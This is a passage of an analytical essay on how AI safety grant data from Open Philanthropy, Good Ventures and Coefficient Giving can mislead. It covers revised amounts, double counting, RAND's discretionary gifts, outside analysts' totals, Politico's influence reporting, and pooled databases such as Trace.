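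Someone trying to work out how much the funder gave to Evans's research won't find this entry by searching the titles and organisations for "Evans", because his name is only in the description. Anyone who does find it could easily count one grant instead of three and credit AI Safety Support with the full amount, since that is the only organisation in the recipient field. Good Ventures reports only the combined sum, so an outsider can't divide it correctly among the three organisations.

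The amount also depends on when the data was downloaded. An earlier version from Open Philanthropy listed $443,716, which is $34,745 more than the newer figure of $408,971. Good Ventures notes that the amount changed in September 2025, but the award date is still April 2023. Longterm Wiki shows both figures on one page, with $444K in the headline, marked "Verified", and $408,971 in the description.

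The amount listed for Evans's next project changed much more. Open Philanthropy originally recommended $838,620 for a new research group under Evans that would test AI models for dangerous capabilities. By February 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Owain Evans Research Group AI Evaluations Research* listed $1,171,120, and by July Good Ventures listed $1,652,076. The recipient was again Effective Ventures Foundation USA, although the group now had its own name, TruthfulAI.

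Counting the original amounts, the two projects received $1,282,336. Counting the latest amounts, they received $2,061,047, or 61% more, but the increase added no new rows to the database. Someone presumably decided to give the second project an extra $813,456, and a reader who counts only new grants would miss that decision.

### When the recipient decides

Some recipients chose how to spend their grants. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and Matheny divided it among several initiatives. The grant's description closely matches that of a $2.5 million gift from May 2025, so the two entries could be the same gift before and after a revision. The table leaves out the $5 million entry to avoid possible double counting.

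Matheny had discretion over how to spend all five gifts in the table. He used the first, $5.5 million, to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the largest gift, $10.5 million in October 2023. Matheny gave part of that to RAND's graduate school and to a new centre for the study of China.

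Another $2.5 million followed in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* lists $6 million from August 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists $2.5 million from May 2025. Good Ventures also mentions support from July 2024, which the table omits because the amount is unclear. Longterm Wiki lists another $10 million from September 2025 for Canary, a RAND project on testing AI systems.

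Good Ventures names the staff who recommended several of these gifts, which is unusual for grants made after 2021. Muehlhauser recommended the gifts of April 2023, October 2023 and May 2025, and Trevor Levin, of the governance team, recommended the August 2024 gift. Muehlhauser and Levin decided to trust Matheny, who decided how to divide the money, so their names don't show who chose the China centre over some other project.

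This freedom may have had limits. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $14 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, on the recommendation of Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the funder's biosecurity work. Matheny spent the money on biosecurity, so someone had probably discussed this use with him beforehand. Matheny would also have known that Open Philanthropy could stop giving if it disliked his choices.

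Other recipients pass money on to people outside their own organisations. Open Philanthropy paid FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, $2.4 million for the expenses of several projects by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez. Resolution plans to use a small part of its base sum to fund alignment research elsewhere and infrastructure it shares with other groups.

Such transfers can also inflate a total. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI from September 2025, which would rank FAR.AI close to OpenAI and RAND. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both Coefficient Giving and CSET among the nonprofit's main supporters for 2025. If CSET's contribution came out of its own Open Philanthropy grants, adding what CSET and FAR.AI received would count that money twice.

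## How outside analysts have used the data

Most outside analysts have focused more on what Open Philanthropy funded than on which of its staff chose the grants. Their results depend heavily on which grants they included and how they categorized them.

### Yearly totals

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, estimates how much money the whole field receives. McAleese used the grant lists of Open Philanthropy and several other funds to add up what they gave to research on reducing risks from advanced AI. He left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and job losses. By his count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, or 12% of its giving to all causes. A few very large grants pulled its mean AI safety grant up to $1.67 million, compared with a median of $257,000.

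McAleese left Open Philanthropy's payments to the Long-Term Future Fund out of the total to avoid counting the same money twice. The fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, got about half its money from Open Philanthropy. McAleese didn't spread multi-year grants over the years they covered, and he said this was why Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much. For example, he counted all of CHAI's five-year renewal in 2021.

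His total for 2023 was $46 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has a far higher figure for 2025. In August 2026 it counted about $400 million in 226 public grants from Coefficient Giving, and by November the count had risen to $409 million in 232 grants, a mean of about $1.8 million. It reached this total by adding up everything in two of the funder's public lists. One is for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and the other is for the GCR Opportunities Fund ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics). Other choices of category give quite different totals for the same year:

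| What counts as AI safety | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Public grants from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund | $324 million |
| Technical safety, security and field-building, according to Coefficient Giving | $351 million |
| Public grants from both funds | $409 million |

The Navigating Transformative AI Fund's total is the smaller of the first two figures, which is surprising because the fund also pays for governance work. The Bulletin takes this as a sign that the public lists are incomplete, and points out that they omit the 2026 grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. At the start of November 2026, the two funds together listed $287 million for the year so far, although Coefficient Giving had committed $352 million in August alone.

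Totals for past years can also go down. Over two weeks in September 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's figure for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, probably because the funder changed the date or category of some grants.

The forecast for 2026 has a similar problem. The Bulletin's summary table gives $1 billion as expected AI safety giving, but its profile of Coefficient Giving describes the same sum as money for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving itself applied the figure to AI and biosecurity together in a hiring notice, but to technical safety, security and field-building alone in its September update. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million in 2026 by then, so the two versions differ by at least that much.

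The funder's own totals, which slightly more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, are a better measure of growth because they use the same categories in both years. Dividing $409 million by McAleese's $46 million gives ninefold growth in two years, but some of that increase comes from counting different things.

### Sorting grants by research topic

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes examined what kind of technical research Open Philanthropy was funding. For his *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, he downloaded its list of grants, kept those under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and removed those he considered policy work. He sorted the rest by topic, mostly based on their titles. The analysis took him a few hours, and he warned that it contained errors.

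Barnes found $28 million in technical grants in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do. Most of these grants came from a single call for proposals. Excluding evaluations, technical funding fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 82.6% in two years.

Barnes seems to have scaled up ten months of grants to a full year, since the 32% of 2024 money that didn't go to evaluations comes to about $9 million. One large grant in November or December would have changed this projection a lot. His starting point, 2022, was also unusually high. The $16.6 million alignment pool and Redwood's $10.7 million grant both date from that year and, if Barnes counted them, make up 44% of his figure. But published grants still fall by 69% without them.

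Sorting by title is a bigger weakness. A title such as "General Support" doesn't show the topic, and the grants for Owain Evans's work on situational awareness could reasonably count either as evaluations or as basic research on how models behave. Barnes's filter also left out field-building grants that Open Philanthropy filed under capacity building. Open Philanthropy's own 2024 figure for technical safety, security and field-building is six times his. Grants from the last weeks of the year, grants filed elsewhere and unpublished grants could all have contributed to the gap.

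Barnes's figures are also hard to reconcile with McAleese's. For 2023, Barnes counts $43.4 million for technical work other than evaluations, and McAleese counts $46 million for AI safety as a whole. That would leave $2.6 million for evaluations and policy combined, yet Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million that year for AI policy training and research. Perhaps Open Philanthropy published some of its 2023 grants after McAleese did his count.

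Barnes worried more about the mix of research than about the total. He classed evaluations, along with forecasting and training, as an "investment" that might help later, and contrasted them with "direct" work on making systems safe. He feared that good tests would show when dangerous AI had arrived but wouldn't stop anyone from building it. One could reply that a company or government that intends to stop at some level of danger needs a test for that level. Whether the 68% is alarming depends on how likely companies and governments are to act on the results, which grant data can't show.

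Peter Favaloro, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical grants, offered an explanation for the low spending in reply to a similar complaint from another writer, Ozzie Gooen. Favaloro agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical funding for a year or two, and said Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people with the right skills. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

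If staff time was the limit, good projects probably went without funding. If there were few good projects, more staff might have made little difference, at least until they had helped start new ones. Barnes's data fit both explanations, because a list of successful grants would look the same either way.

Open Philanthropy then tried to increase its technical grantmaking. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, nearly four times what Barnes had projected for all of 2024 excluding evaluations, with more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and staff aimed to answer within two weeks. The call listed 21 research areas, seven of them on making the inner workings of models easier to understand. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew well and was not a ranking of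 the most important research. The staff therefore influenced the mix of topics before anyone had applied, which readers could not tell from any single investigator's name.

Later grants reversed the decline. The $28.7 million that Longterm Wiki lists for FAR.AI in September 2025 is slightly more than Barnes's total for all technical work in 2024, although it covers three years. But staff time remained scarce. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving called it the main obstacle to having more impact, and Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at 30 to 60. The shortage supports Favaloro's first explanation but doesn't answer Barnes's question about why evaluations got such a large share in 2024.

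### Tracing influence in Washington

Journalists have used grant amounts to argue that Open Philanthropy had too much power over AI policy. The best-known example is Brendan Bordelon's Politico article of October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon followed grants to organisations in Washington, then used documents, interviews and online biographies to find where the people those organisations paid were working.

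Bordelon's main example was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays for technology fellows in government and at think tanks. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. By the time of the article, Horizon fellows worked in the offices of the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation. Another worked for Richard Blumenthal, a senator who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI. Bordelon also listed Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, whose experts advise Congress. Critics told him they feared that the funding would draw lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

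The funder and its grantees rejected the charge. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not select people for their views on long-term AI risk or send them to particular offices. RAND and CSET said funders had no say in their findings, and the offices of Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich said the senators made their own decisions.

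All of these people had a stake in the answer, and Bordelon found one document that seems to conflict with what they told him. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that it welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview.

Grant data support only the first step of the argument, that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon. Showing that the funder controlled a bill would also require evidence that it influenced Horizon's choice of fellows, that the fellows promoted the funder's views, and that the senators followed the fellows' advice. A grantee that changed its position after receiving money, or lost its funding after disagreeing with the funder, would be much better evidence.

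RAND comes closest to such a case. In April 2023, the month of its $5.5 million grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked recipients not to post it on the public internet. RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on its recommendations. The timing is suggestive, but Alstott may have held these views long before the grant, and Open Philanthropy may have chosen RAND because people there already shared its concerns.

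Money can still affect a debate in that case by giving people with certain views more staff and time. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a study of technology companies' funding of computer scientists, similarly argues that funders can influence research without intending to manipulate anyone. Bordelon's evidence is a good reason to think that Open Philanthropy made concern about catastrophic risk better represented in Washington, but it is weak evidence that the funder told anyone what to say.

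The article also suggested that the network might serve AI companies with ties to the funder. But those companies disagreed on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had called for it, while a co-founder of Anthropic had publicly opposed it. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default donate their shares in any AI company they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes a financial motive, but not the personal connections that Bordelon described.

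Staff names would make this kind of analysis more precise. Bordelon reported that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, without a financial interest according to Levine. Good Ventures says Muehlhauser recommended the April 2023 gift to RAND. Together, these facts identify one person whose two roles might have conflicted, which readers couldn't learn from the total for RAND.

The claims became stronger as other outlets repeated them. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is at best half right, because the funder published most of its grants and Horizon had fellows' biographies on its website, though Levine had declined to say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows after the first $3 million. Later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured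 influence* reported $2.9 million for Horizon from Open Philanthropy and another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, which it called "another nonprofit". Good Ventures relied on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so the same staff probably recommended both sums, but readers of the article could easily conclude that two funders had each judged Horizon worth supporting.

### Pooled databases

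Newer databases combine the records of many funders. The largest described here is Trace, which Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public, launched in August 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, it began with $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By November it had reached $3.5 billion. Manifund draws on funders' own lists, American tax filings, recipients' announcements and Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, so Trace can include grants that a funder hasn't listed.

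Combining sources also makes it easier to trace money that a donor gives through several organisations. In 2026 Moskovitz became the second donor to the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had previously relied on the investor Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz's share of the round was $29 million, and the round had twelve part-time recommenders, two of them anonymous. Someone who looked only at Coefficient Giving's grants would miss this money and the people who advised on it.

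Trace's wider coverage makes it somewhat less accurate. Manifund mostly uses AI to label grants by cause and warns that the labels may be wrong. It also fills gaps with its own estimates, which it marks. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which publishes few figures, Trace lists an all-time total of $47 million but itemises only 9% of it. Adding up Trace's records therefore mixes actual grants with estimates.

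Manifund's *Trace* has pages for grants, funders and recipients, but no page for browsing by staff member, so it is little help in finding out who made a decision. Manifund's main platform does show who made funding decisions. Its page for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, names people who directed money to it, with the amount each gave and their reasons. For example, Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla each gave $50,000. This shows that a funder can publish names and reasons together, though Manifund moved only about $6 million in 2025 and may face less political scrutiny than Coefficient Giving.

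### Refusals and missing proposals

Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, but it doesn't publish an acceptance rate. Some smaller funders disclose more. McAleese reports that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, distributed $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Similar figures for Open Philanthropy in 2024 would have let outsiders check Favaloro's suggestion that it was short of good projects.

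Even an acceptance rate would leave out a lot, because Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, and a researcher whom the staff never contact may not apply. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes many small projects and independent researchers that the large funders miss. The site is meant to list them publicly so that other donors can find them.

Some people may also never apply because they expect a refusal. This possibility was central to a long dispute on the forums where AI safety researchers discuss funding. In June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* reported that the foundation would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thought the change went much further. According to *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a summary of a podcast interview, he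 believed that the donor, Moskovitz, had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024. Habryka argued that projects then had to be obviously safe for that reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to ask for exceptions. The podcast's hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided.

Other critics said that the funder avoided anything on the political right. Its governance staff replied that Good Ventures did not consider itself a suitable funder for some right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy, but that they recommended such projects to other donors and had found few good ones. If so, the staff influenced some grants that don't appear in Good Ventures' records, and Good Ventures' preferences ruled out others before any investigator could recommend them.

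Outsiders' guesses about what the funder would refuse can be wrong. One critic tentatively listed Redwood Research among the groups it would no longer fund, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving announced more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Moskovitz is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Habryka announced in July 2026, though his donation is mainly for other groups' projects.

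But a mistaken belief about the funder can still change what people do. Suppose ten groups want to work on a topic and eight hear that Coefficient Giving won't support it. If those eight don't apply and the funder rejects the other two, a complete list of rejections would have two entries, and the topic would seem to interest hardly anyone. If the rumour was false, the funder might have lost several projects it would have liked. A group might also change its plans to suit the funder and win a grant. The database would then list the new project but not the one the group originally wanted to do.
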